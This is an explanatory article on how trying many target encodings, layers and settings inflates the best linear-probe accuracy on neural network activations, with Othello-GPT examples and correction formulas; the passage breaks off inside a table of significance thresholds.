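# Inflated linear probe results when many target variables are tried, and how to correct for it

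## Linear probes and the search for a target variable

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a variable they choose, while keeping the network fixed. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the activations encode that variable in an easily readable form. Since about 2015, interpretability researchers have used linear probes to look for grammar, geography, the truth of a statement and the position of pieces on a game board.

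A variable such as "the state of the game" can be defined in several ways, and a probe can be trained on any layer of a network with various settings. Researchers often try many combinations and report the best score. The best of many scores tends to exceed what the same probe would get on fresh data, even when the network encodes nothing of interest. Selection inflation is the size of that excess.

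### How a probe works and how researchers score it

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers at a given layer for an input are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, or moves in a game), and each token has one list of activations at every layer. A small transformer with 8 layers and 512 numbers per list produces 472 lists when it reads a game of 59 moves, and a researcher can probe any of them.

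Write *h* for one list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of the probe:

ŷ = g(W*h* + b)

W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, b is a list of constants, and g turns the raw scores into a prediction. For classification, g is softmax, which converts scores to probabilities; for regression, g leaves the scores unchanged. Each row of W is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe picks the class whose direction best fits *h*, allowing for the constants. To train the probe, researchers run inputs with known answers through the frozen network, record *h* for each, and adjust W and b to minimise the prediction error. They usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, because a probe with 512 weights per class and only a few hundred training examples can fit chance patterns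 in its data.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little, so researchers hold back part of the data and measure the share of those examples that the probe gets right, called its held-out accuracy. High held-out accuracy shows that the variable can be decoded from the activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, whether the network uses the variable is a separate question, and answering it takes experiments that alter the activations.

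Held-out accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from a probe that has learned nothing. The chance level depends on how many classes there are and how common each is. It is 50% for two equally common classes, and 90% if one class makes up 90% of the examples and the probe always predicts that class. A probe can also beat the chance level by luck. Suppose a target has two equally common values and a probe gets 15 of 20 held-out examples right. Under the null hypothesis, the activations carry no information about the target and each prediction is in effect a coin toss. The 20 predictions then have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong, and 21,700 of them have 15 or more right. The probability of getting at least 15 right by luck is therefore 0.021.

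That number is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is one-sided here, since only scores above chance count. Many fields conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null hypothesis, but the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation also assumes a single probe, fixed before the researcher saw any held-out score.

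### One board, several encodings

The best-known case of a probing result that depended on how the target was defined comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so working out the board from the moves takes some computation.

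Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict a legal next move from the sequence of moves alone. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to recover each square's state as black, white or empty, splitting the pairs of activation and square state 8:2 at random into training and validation sets. Linear probes had error rates from 20.4% at the best layer to 23.1% at the worst, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% for probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear way.

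What would a probe score that had learned nothing? After *t* moves, 60 − *t* of the 64 squares are empty, and averaged over the 59 positions that the network reads this makes 47%. So always answering "empty" is right 47% of the time and wrong 53% of the time. (Li and colleagues print 52.95% for this guess, which fits as an error rate, though a footnote of theirs gives the error as 47%.)

Nanda soon overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity in a 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda looked at individual neurons and found that some fired on every other move. One in layer 5 responded to "D1 white and E2 black" on odd moves and to the reverse on even moves. Nanda then trained separate linear probes on the odd and even moves. Each was nearly perfect, and one was close to the negative of the other. The network predicts moves for both players,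 and its activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

The black/white labels hid this because a disc's colour is a product of two variables. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *s* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then *m·s*, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Given either *m* or *s* alone, the colour is black about half the time, so it is uncorrelated with each. A linear probe can only add its inputs, so even with access to *m* and *s* as separate directions, it gains nothing from weighting them. It can still recognise the empty squares, and if it guessed at random on the rest it would score 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 73%. Linear probes score close to that on black/white labels.

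The full paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), followed the same year. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on Li and colleagues' network with 3.5 million games, though the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They used 512 games to decide when to stop training and tested on 1,000 others. The probes reached at best 75.0% with black/white/empty labels and 99.6% with mine/yours/empty labels. Always predicting the most likely state of a given square at a given move number, estimated from 60,000 games, scored 61.8%. This baseline is much higher than 47%, though it uses no information about the game in progress except the move number.

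Two later papers repeated the comparison. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network and probed all its layers with both sets of labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, probed the original network on 1,000 games, split by game into 60% for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and 20% for a single final test. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the best layer, or for Garg at the layer chosen on the selection games.

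| Study | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | not tried |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| Garg | 74.5% | 98.6% |

Garg compares the probes with a predictor that uses only which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without computing any flips. This predictor is right 80% of the time, more often than the linear black/white probe. The mine/yours probe closes 92% of the gap between the predictor's accuracy and a perfect score.

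This result is not selection inflation, because a gap of some 24 points, measured on hundreds of held-out games and found again in a separately trained network, is far too large for luck. The finding also extends beyond the standard game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on variants of Othello with altered rules and could read mine, yours and empty linearly in each. The case gives researchers a good reason to search over target variables, since a probe failed even though the information was there, and changing the labels made it readable. Nanda and colleagues concluded that a probing study risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network, since black and white are natural categories for a human onlooker but were the wrong ones for reading this network linearly.

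A target encoding is a definition of the variable that a probe must predict. A single Othello position allows many encodings. Besides the two sets of labels above, Nanda and colleagues probed for whether the latest move had flipped a square. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on the same network to separate legal from illegal moves, and to distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and moving out of turn. Asking whether one square is empty, black, white, mine or yours gives five more encodings, each with a yes/no target. For a less well-defined subject, such as a language model's representation of its user's mood, there are no game rules to limit the possible encodings.

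### The choices that multiply

Besides the target encoding, researchers choose which layer and token positions to probe, and both choices affect the results. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best single layer of the Qwen2.5 language models was 64% to 80% of the way through the network at every model size. With 100,000 labelled examples, probing that layer instead of the last one reduced the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. A learned weighting of the last several token positions beat the last token alone with 10,000 labels, but the last token alone was best with 100.

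Another choice is the strength of the regularisation penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a check of whether this one setting affected its results, which required 14,625 scores (45 datasets × 13 layers × 5 seeds × 5 penalties). At every layer, average accuracy moved by no more than 0.012 when the penalty went up or down tenfold from its default.

Changing the seed, the number that fixes the random elements of training, can change a probe's results a little or a lot. Li and colleagues repeated their linear probes with 100 seeds, and the error rates had standard deviations below 0.1 percentage points. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, one probe on one model scored 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5% with three different seeds. Every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 items.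 With so few items, a handful of additional correct answers can make chance-level accuracy look like a finding.

The last choice is the metric, and accuracy is the simplest. Nanda and colleagues switched to the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, for the flipped squares because few squares flip on any one move. Cao and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Two probes can rank differently under different metrics, so a researcher who picks the metric after seeing the results has one more way to find a probe that scores well.

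Researchers seldom try every combination. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose its probe design in steps. It first fixed logistic regression on activations averaged over tokens and kept the five best layers. It then chose among three kinds of probe and three ways of using the tokens, and decided whether to rescale the inputs. The final design for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model used layer 33. Tuning in steps takes fewer fits than a full grid, but each step still keeps whatever scored best. The search behind a result includes everything the researchers tried, including encodings and layers they left out of the paper.

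### An invented search

The running example is a made-up study with made-up numbers. A team has a board-game network with 24 layers and wants to know whether its activations encode which side is ahead. "Ahead" can be defined in several ways, so the team defines six binary target encodings: whether black has more discs, whether the player to move has more discs, whether the player to move has more legal moves, and three similar ones. The team holds out 200 positions for scoring, five from each of 40 games not used in training, and picks them so that every encoding splits them 100 to 100. Chance accuracy is therefore 50% for every encoding.

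The team uses one token position, one seed and one metric. For each of the six encodings, it trains a linear probe at each of the 24 layers with each of five penalty strengths, which makes 6 × 24 × 5 = 720 probes. It scores them all on the same 200 positions, and the best probe gets 124 right, an accuracy of 62%.

Taken alone, 124 correct out of 200 (62%) is an impressive score. A probe that guessed at random would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼) ≈ 7.1, so 124 is 3.4 standard deviations above chance. The one-sided p-value, the binomial probability of 124 or more correct guesses, is about 0.0004. This calculation favors the probe by treating the 200 positions as independent, although they come in groups of five from the same game. If the team had trained only this probe, it could reasonably claim to have found something. But it trained 720 and picked this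 one for its score on these same positions, so the 62% should be compared with the best score that 720 probes would reach by chance.

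## How far the best of many scores rises by chance

If the activations in the invented study carry no information about which side is ahead, each probe's number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution used in the earlier calculation, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 7.1. About 71% of such probes get between 93 and 107 answers right.

Now the team trains a second probe, independent of the first, and keeps whichever scores higher. Each probe alone still averages 100, but the better of the two averages 104. The average rises because when one score is high by chance and the other is low, the team keeps only the high one.

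### The exact formula

Palatucci and Carlson (2008), in *On the Chance Accuracies of Large Collections of Classifiers*, calculated how far the best score rises by chance for any number of classifiers. They count errors instead of correct answers, so the best of *M* classifiers is the one with the fewest errors. Let *X* be the number of errors that one uninformative classifier makes on *N* examples, with the same probability of error on each. The goal is to find the mean of the smallest of *M* such counts.

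The mean of any count that cannot be negative equals the probability that it exceeds 0, plus the probability that it exceeds 1, and so on. The smallest of *M* error counts exceeds *i* only if all *M* of them do. If the classifiers are independent, this has probability P(*X* > *i*)ᴹ. Adding up these probabilities, dividing by *N* and subtracting from 1 gives the highest expected chance accuracy:

E[best accuracy] = 1 − (1/N) × [P(X > 0)ᴹ + P(X > 1)ᴹ + … + P(X > N − 1)ᴹ]

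If two classifiers guess on two examples with two equally likely classes, each makes at least one error with probability 0.75 and two errors with probability 0.25. Squaring these gives the probabilities that both classifiers make at least that many errors, 0.5625 and 0.0625. Their sum, 0.625, is the better classifier's expected number of errors, so its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.625/2, or about 69%. For larger cases, Palatucci and Carlson write each P(*X* > *i*) as an incomplete beta function, which numerical software computes directly, so the formula takes one line of code. The number of classes affects the result only through the probability of an error.

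Their own illustration is an office football pool in which 200 people predict 20 games by tossing a coin. The best participant can expect to get 80% right. Nobody is likely to get all 20 right, since the chance for each person is 1 in 1,048,576. A single guesser has a probability of 0.021 of getting 15 or more right, as in the earlier example of 20 predictions, but the probability that at least one of the 200 does is 0.98.

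In the invented study, *M* is 720 and *N* is 200. If the 720 probes were independent and had learned nothing, the best would get 122.2 positions right on average, or 61.1%. The same probe would average 50% on fresh positions, so the selection inflation is about 11 points. The team's 62% is less than one point above the best score expected from a network that encodes nothing.

A single uninformative probe gets 124 or more answers right (at least 62%) with probability 0.00042. Among 720 independent uninformative probes, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00042)⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.26. For the best of the 720 to have a p-value below 0.05 after accounting for the search, it would need at least 128 correct answers, or 64%.

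Much of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. The table shows the formula's results for searches of increasing size, assuming 200 balanced positions and independent, uninformative probes.

| Probes tried | A search of this size | Expected best accuracy | Probability that the best reaches 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one probe, fixed in advance | 50.0% | 0.0004 |
| 6 | six encodings, one layer, one penalty | 54.5% | 0.003 |
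| 24 | one encoding, all layers, one penalty | 56.9% | 0.01 |
| 120 | one encoding, all layers, five penalties | 59.1% | 0.05 |
| 720 | the full search | 61.1% | 0.26 |
| 7,200 | the full search with ten seeds | 63.3% | 0.95 |

Going from 1 probe to 24 adds nearly 7 points, while going from 720 to 7,200 adds only about 2. A researcher who tries just a couple of dozen layers therefore already gets more than half of the inflation of the full search. The pattern in the last column is different, because a fixed score far out in the tail becomes likely only with many attempts.

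### Why the excess grows with the square root of a logarithm

The formula gives exact numbers but hides the pattern. There is a simple upper limit that shows it. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single uninformative probe's accuracy, which for two balanced classes is 1/(2√N), or 3.5 points when *N* is 200. Then the best of *M* probes exceeds chance on average by at most

σ × √(2 ln M)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. Call the excess of probe *i* over chance Zᵢ, and take any positive number *s*. The exponential of a mean is never larger than the mean of the exponential, so exp(s·E[max Z]) is at most E[exp(s·max Z)]. The largest of several positive terms is no larger than their sum, so this is at most the sum of the *M* means E[exp(s·Zᵢ)]. For a normal distribution each of those means is exp(s²σ²/2), which makes the total *M* times that. Taking logarithms and dividing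 by *s* gives

E[max Z] ≤ (ln M)/s + sσ²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln M)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln M). The theorem in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) covers every variable whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and a binomial accuracy qualifies.

The proof doesn't require the probes to be independent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means however the terms are related. Nobel (2023) makes the same point about the normal case in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. The limit therefore holds for a real search, where layers and settings overlap. For 720 probes and 200 positions, it is 12.8 points above chance, or a best score of 62.8%, compared with the exact 61.1% for independent probes. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a closer approximation for independent normal scores in *Accurate approximation of the expected value,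 standard deviation, and probability density function*. The expected maximum of *n* such scores is about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. For 720 probes this is 3.15 standard deviations, or 11.1 points, which agrees with the exact formula.

A pocket calculator is enough to evaluate both expressions before any probe is trained. A team that expects an effect of five points above chance can then see that a search of 720 probes on 200 positions could produce ten points by chance alone.

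### Correlated probes and the effective number of comparisons

The 720 probes in the invented study are not independent. All of them make predictions about the same 200 positions. Neighbouring layers of a transformer have similar activations because each layer changes its input only a little. Neighbouring penalties give similar weights, and in the earlier check on tabular models the penalty hardly affected average accuracy. Two probes that make almost the same predictions for the same labels get almost the same score, so trying the second does little to raise the best score.

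Changing how a target is encoded can amount to a fresh attempt, while changing the penalty hardly does. If the predictions are independent of the labels and both answers are equally common, the correlation between two probes' scores is the correlation between their predictions multiplied by the correlation between their labels. For example, "black has more discs" and "the player to move has more discs" are the same label when black is to move and opposite labels when white is. If each player is to move in half of the positions, the two sets of labels are uncorrelated, so the scores are uncorrelated even if the two probes always make the same predictions.

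If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess of the best score over chance is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent. Each score's deviation from chance is the sum of a part shared by all the probes, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part is zero on average and doesn't affect which probe scores best, so the expected excess comes only from the individual parts, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ).

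The effective number of comparisons expresses this shrinkage as a count. It is the number of independent attempts that would inflate the best score as much as the actual, correlated attempts do. For 720 uninformative probes on 200 positions, with a normal approximation to the scores, the model gives these values:

| Correlation between any two scores | Expected best accuracy | Effective number of comparisons | Probability that the best reaches 62% |
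|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 720 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 57.9% | about 47 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 55.0% | about 8 | 0.02 |

Correlation between the scores strongly affects how surprising the team's 62% is. If the scores are independent, 62% is unremarkable, but if they all correlate at 0.8, chance would produce it fairly rarely. We can't tell which case applies from the number of probes alone. For six encodings, 24 layers and five penalties, the truth is probably in between, with high correlations within each encoding and lower ones across encodings.

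Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves an excess of five points. Lopes (2018), in *On the Maximum of Dependent Gaussian Random Variables*, treats the more general case in which the correlations differ but none exceeds some value ρ. For any fraction smaller than √(1 − ρ), the same factor as in the simple model, the paper bounds the probability that the maximum of *n* standard normal variables stays below that fraction of √(2 ln n). In a real search a few pairs of probes are nearly identical, so the largest correlation is close to 1 and the bound is of little use for the search as a whole. But the best score of a search is never lower than the best score of any part of it. If the six encodings have uncorrelated labels, the six probes at one layer and one penalty already give an expected best score of 54.5%, so the expected best score of all 720 probes is at least that high, however redundant the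 other 714 are.

Palatucci and Carlson treat their formula as an upper bound for this reason. They meant it for selecting features, where each classifier uses a single measurement, such as the activity of one brain region or one gene, and researchers keep the measurements whose classifiers do well. The formula's value proved too strict a threshold for that purpose. They therefore put the threshold halfway between ordinary chance and the highest expected chance accuracy, and on brain scans and colon cancer data this gave test accuracies close to those of the best possible threshold. The compromise does not suit claims about what a network encodes. In the invented study it would accept any probe with at least 112 correct answers, and about 37 of 720 uninformative probes would pass. A classifier built from selected features can tolerate some useless inputs, but here each of those 37 probes would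 lead to a false claim about what a layer encodes.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how correlated image classifiers are in practice. Among 66 models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, two models were both right or both wrong on an image 85% of the time on average, against 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The paper also reports an automated search over network designs for a smaller image collection. A sample of 20 models from that search, with a mean accuracy of 96.8%, agreed on 97.5% of images, which also gives a correlation of about 0.6. These were good classifiers, and the same images tend to be easy or hard for all of them, so uninformative probes need not be as correlated.

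Researchers in genetics and metabolism have long estimated an effective number when they test hundreds of correlated molecules for a link with a disease. Peluso, Glen and Ebbels (2021), in *Multiple-testing correction in metabolome-wide association studies*, define it as 0.05 divided by a significance threshold. To find the threshold, they shuffle the outcome among the people studied, test every molecule, record the smallest p-value, and repeat this many times. The threshold is the value that the smallest p-value falls below in 5% of the shuffles. In simulations with 650 molecules, the effective number was 554 when the correlations were below 0.25, 134 when they were around 0.6, 36 around 0.8 and only 3 at 0.95 or more. On real blood samples, the ratio of the effective number to the actual number of tests varied a good deal with how the same kind of measurement was processed. It was 352 to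 655 in one version and 2,744 to 30,590 in another.

These figures exceed what the simple model would give. At a correlation of 0.6, the average best of 650 scores in that model matches that of about 25 independent ones, while Peluso and colleagues find 134. The numbers differ because the first is based on the average best score and the second on a 5% threshold. The common part of correlated scores does not raise the average of the best score, but it makes the best score vary more from one search to the next, and a 5% threshold has to allow for the searches in which the common part happens to be high. An effective number estimated for one purpose should therefore not be reused for another.

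There are also shortcuts that skip the shuffling. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out several, all based on the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the tests, which indicate how many separate directions of variation the tests contain. One of the formulas in that comparison is

k_eff = 1 + (k − 1) × (1 − Var(λ)/k)

where *k* is the number of tests and Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues. It behaves properly at the extremes. Uncorrelated tests have eigenvalues all equal to 1, so the variance is zero and the formula returns *k*. Perfectly correlated tests have a single eigenvalue equal to *k*, the variance is *k*, and the formula returns 1. In between it can be badly off. Peluso and colleagues found that it gave 239 effective tests out of 650 at correlations around 0.8, where shuffling gave 36. An error in that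 direction is conservative, since it exaggerates the inflation, but it could lead a team to dismiss a real finding.

### An experiment with shuffled labels

Calculations like these make assumptions about correlation that may not hold in a real search. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, instead measured the effect on two well-known medical data sets. One has the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from colon tumours and 22 from normal tissue. The other has 5,908 genes in 102 samples, 52 from prostate cancers and 50 normal.

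They tried 124 variants of classifier, built from ten standard methods including nearest neighbours, discriminant analysis, neural networks, random forests and penalised logistic regression. For six of the methods they first selected between 10 and 500 genes, using three different criteria, and for three methods they tried several values of a setting such as the number of neighbours. They estimated each variant's error by five-fold cross-validation, which is a sound procedure for one classifier. They split the samples into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test set.

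To measure how low the best error falls by chance, they shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" among the samples 20 times. Shuffling breaks any link between genes and labels but preserves the correlations among genes. For each shuffle, they recorded the lowest error among the 124 variants. The median of these lowest errors was 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data, while the median error over all 124 × 20 fits was 43% and 52%, respectively. Reporting only the best variant therefore lowered the apparent error by 12 percentage points on the colon data and 11 on the prostate data.

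They then fixed some of the choices in advance and searched over the rest, which shows how much each kind of choice contributes.

| Choices left open | Colon, median lowest error | Prostate, median lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 41% |
| Everything but the methods' settings | 32% | 42% |
| Everything but the number of genes | 33% | 43% |
| Everything but the criterion for selecting genes | 33% | 44% |
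| Only the method and its settings | 34% | 46% |
| Nothing (median of all fits) | 43% | 52% |

Fixing any one of these secondary choices reduced the bias by only 1 to 3 points, because the others still allowed many variants to select from. Within a single method, each choice contributed about equally. For nearest neighbours on the prostate data, the lowest error was 43% with nothing fixed, 45% with either the number of neighbours or the number of genes fixed, and 47% with the selection criterion fixed.

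Boulesteix and Strobl conclude that the choice among the ten methods is the largest source of bias. The colon data support this more strongly than the prostate data, where the method and its settings account for 6 of the 11 points. However, the colon classes are unequal, so always answering "tumour" gives an error of 35%, and some methods came close to that on shuffled labels. The median error was 36% for neural networks and for one kind of discriminant analysis, against 48% for another. Part of the 12 points therefore comes from a consistent difference between methods that favour the larger class and methods that do not. Measured against the 35%, the best variant gained only about 4 points by luck. The prostate classes are almost equal, so the prostate figures are a better guide to how much the best score rises by chance.

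For 124 independent guessers, the formula gives an average lowest error of about 37% on 102 balanced samples. The lowest error among the 124 variants was 41%, which is what roughly 20 independent guessers would reach if each had an expected error of 50%, or about 50 if each had an expected error of 52%. This estimate is rough because cross-validated errors vary somewhat more than binomial ones, but it suggests that trying an assortment of quite different methods on the same samples amounted to a few dozen separate attempts.

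With the true labels, the lowest error was 11% on the colon data and about 6% on the prostate data, far below any error from the shuffled labels, so the genes do carry information. Boulesteix and Strobl also tried the true labels on random subsets containing 60% to 95% of the samples. The median lowest error hardly changed, and they explain this by two effects that cancel. Each classifier gets worse with less data, but the 124 estimated errors also scatter more widely, so the lowest of them falls further below its true value.

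### Patterns in a random network

Interpretability researchers have run into the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

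*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a counterpart in language models. It uses an untrained BERT, a transformer for text, with all its weights set at random. The paper runs this network on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averages the activations over the tokens of each sentence. At each layer it extracts the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlates each one with the sentiment label. Of the many combinations of layer and component tested, those with a p-value below 0.05 are coloured in a grid, which then looks like a map of where the network stores sentiment.

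With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to colour a cell, though it accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. If there were no real correlations, 5% of the cells would still be coloured on average. The paper deliberately leaves out the correction and says these weak correlations would probably not survive one. Not everything in the example is due to luck, though. A random network still passes on some information about its input words, so a probe trained on its layers is more accurate than chance regardless of the number of attempts. Only a comparison with randomised networks can separate that effect from what training adds.

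### Searching in steps

Everything so far assumes that the team fixes its list of probes before looking at any held-out score. Researchers often instead see which layers did well, then try new encodings there, and perhaps combine the best probes. Once later choices depend on earlier scores, the limit of σ√(2 ln M) no longer holds with M set to the number of probes trained. Mania and colleagues note that the error of a held-out estimate is on the order of √(ln k / n) for *k* models fixed in advance and *n* test examples, but can grow to the order of √(k/n) when an analyst adapts to the scores.

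Combining probes can inflate accuracy more than picking the best one. Suppose 720 independent probes that have learned nothing are each scored on the same 200 positions. The best single probe would score 61%. Reversing the predictions of every probe that scored below 50% puts all of them at or slightly above chance on these positions. Their slight leans towards the right answers add up, so a majority vote of the 720 gets about 93% of the 200 right. On fresh positions, the vote would get 50%.

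Nobody would do exactly this in good faith, but averaging the layers that scored best, or keeping the token positions that helped, is a mild form of it. In practice the damage seems to be smaller than it could be in theory. Recht and Schmidt, two of Mania's co-authors, had earlier worked with others to build new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark, whose original test sets had been reused for years. Accuracy dropped on the new test sets, but they found that little or none of the drop came from adapting to the old ones. Mania and colleagues explain this by the similarity between models. The image benchmarks also have many thousands of test images, while a typical probing study has fewer test examples.

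### When the effect is too small to matter

The inflation shrinks with the standard deviation of a single score, so a large enough held-out set makes it negligible. For 720 independent, uninformative probes and two balanced classes, the expected excess is 1.1 points with 20,000 test examples and 0.7 points with 50,000. Mania and colleagues calculate that if 257,397 models, all fixed in advance and each with a true accuracy of 75.6%, were scored on 50,000 images, there would be a 95% probability that every measured accuracy was within one point of the truth. That number of models makes no allowance for similarity between them, and it grows about fourfold when the observed similarity is taken into account. Accuracies near 50% vary more, so the same calculation allows only about 6,000 models there, which is still far more than most probing studies train.

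This holds only if the examples are independent. A test set of 1,000 Othello games contains up to 3.8 million states of single squares, but squares on one board and successive positions in one game are closely related, so the number of games is a better guide to the amount of evidence. Likewise, 50,000 tokens from 100 documents provide much less evidence than 50,000 independent tokens. The invented study has the same problem on a small scale because it uses five positions per game, so its 61.1% is, if anything, too low for independent probes.

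Trying many targets is also very unlikely to explain a score far above chance, even on a small test set. The probability that an uninformative probe gets 160 or more of 200 balanced positions right is about 2 in 10¹⁸. Multiplying this by the number of scores compared gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one is that high by chance. The limit is negligible for 720 scores, and even for a million. It holds however the scores are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So the 99.6% for Othello's mine/yours labels needs no correction for the handful of encodings that Nanda and colleagues tried.

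A reported accuracy near 100% is also close to the true accuracy, for two reasons. The standard deviation of an accuracy *p* measured on *N* examples is √(p(1 − p)/N), which with 200 examples is 3.5 points at 50% but 0.7 points at 99%. And a score cannot exceed 100%, so a probe with a true accuracy of 99% can gain at most one point by chance.

When the best probe's true accuracy is between chance and 100%, the inflation depends on how close the other probes' true accuracies are to it. If one probe has a true accuracy of 90% and the other 719 have learned nothing, that probe scores highest practically every time, and its score is hardly inflated. If 24 layers all have a true accuracy of 70%, each layer's score on 200 examples has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the best would show about 76% if the scores were independent. The network does encode the variable in that case, and the p-value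 would be tiny with or without a correction. But the 76% is still six points too high, and the layer that produced it may be no better than the other 23.

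## Few classes and few examples

In the invented study, with two classes and 200 test positions, the best of 720 uninformative probes beats chance by 11 points on average. With the same search, this excess would be larger on 40 positions and smaller on 2,000, and it would also change with eight classes instead of two. Probing studies vary a lot in both the number of classes and the number of test examples. A test set may have 80 items if a team writes them by hand, or millions if they come from game records.

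### One scale for any number of classes

Raw accuracies are hard to compare when the number of classes differs, since 40% is below chance with two classes and far above it with eight. If *a* is the accuracy and the *K* classes are equally common, the rescaled score

s = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. The team's 62% on two classes becomes 0.24.

An uninformative probe gets each of *N* test examples right with probability 1/K, so the variance of its accuracy is (1/K)(1 − 1/K)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by 1 − 1/K gives the standard deviation of *s*, which simplifies to 1/√((K − 1)N). The best of *M* independent probes lies on average z_M standard deviations above chance, where z_M is the expected maximum of *M* standard normal variables. Therefore

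expected excess of the best score ≈ z_M / √((K − 1)N)

For 100 probes z_M is 2.51. The table gives the excess for the best of 100 uninformative probes on the rescaled score.

| Test examples | 2 classes | 4 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The normal approximation is slightly low when there are many classes and few examples. For eight classes and 40 examples, the exact binomial formula gives 0.17.

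The expected excess depends on the number of classes K and the number of examples N only through the product (K − 1)N, so an eight-class probe scored on 100 examples has the same expected excess as a two-class probe scored on 700. With eight classes, a guess is right only one time in eight, so runs of lucky answers are rarer. The advantage of having more classes is smaller in raw accuracy. With 100 examples, the best of 100 probes beats chance by about 12 percentage points for two classes, 11 for four and 9 for eight.

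A team needs four times as many test examples to halve the excess. The number of probes matters much less. Going from 100 probes to 10,000 raises z_M from 2.51 to 3.85, and 2.4 times as many test examples are enough to offset that increase.

Finer encodings are not always better. Suppose the team replaces "which side is ahead" with eight equally common bands, four for each side, and the network encodes only the side. A probe that reads the side perfectly and guesses among that side's four bands is right 25% of the time, which is a rescaled score of 0.14. With 100 test examples, that isn't far above the 0.09 or 0.10 that the best of 100 uninformative probes would reach. The same information would give a perfect score on the two-class question.

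The number of classes also affects what counts as success. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of how language models learn the link between nouns and shapes, preregistered a three-class probe that had to score above 33%. On the study's 80 items, random guessing would meet that criterion about half the time. The researchers then ran a ten-class probe, which reached 99.2% at layer 6, where chance is 10%. Luck can't explain that score even on 80 items, but a three-class score of 40% would have met the registered criterion and been weak evidence.

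### Thresholds for one probe and for a hundred

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, calculated how high an accuracy must be to count as statistically significant. They wrote for neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain signals, often with fewer than 100 examples, and treat any accuracy above the chance level of 50% or 25% as significant. They calculated their thresholds from the binomial distribution, in the same way as the p-value for the invented study's best probe.

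The table lists their thresholds for p below 0.05. For a search over 100 independent, uninformative probes, it also lists the average accuracy of the best probe and the threshold that probe must pass to keep the risk of a false positive at 5%. A score must exceed the threshold, not just equal it.

| Test examples | Classes | Threshold, one probe | Average best of 100 | Threshold, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
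| 40 | 2 | 62.5% | 70% | 75% |
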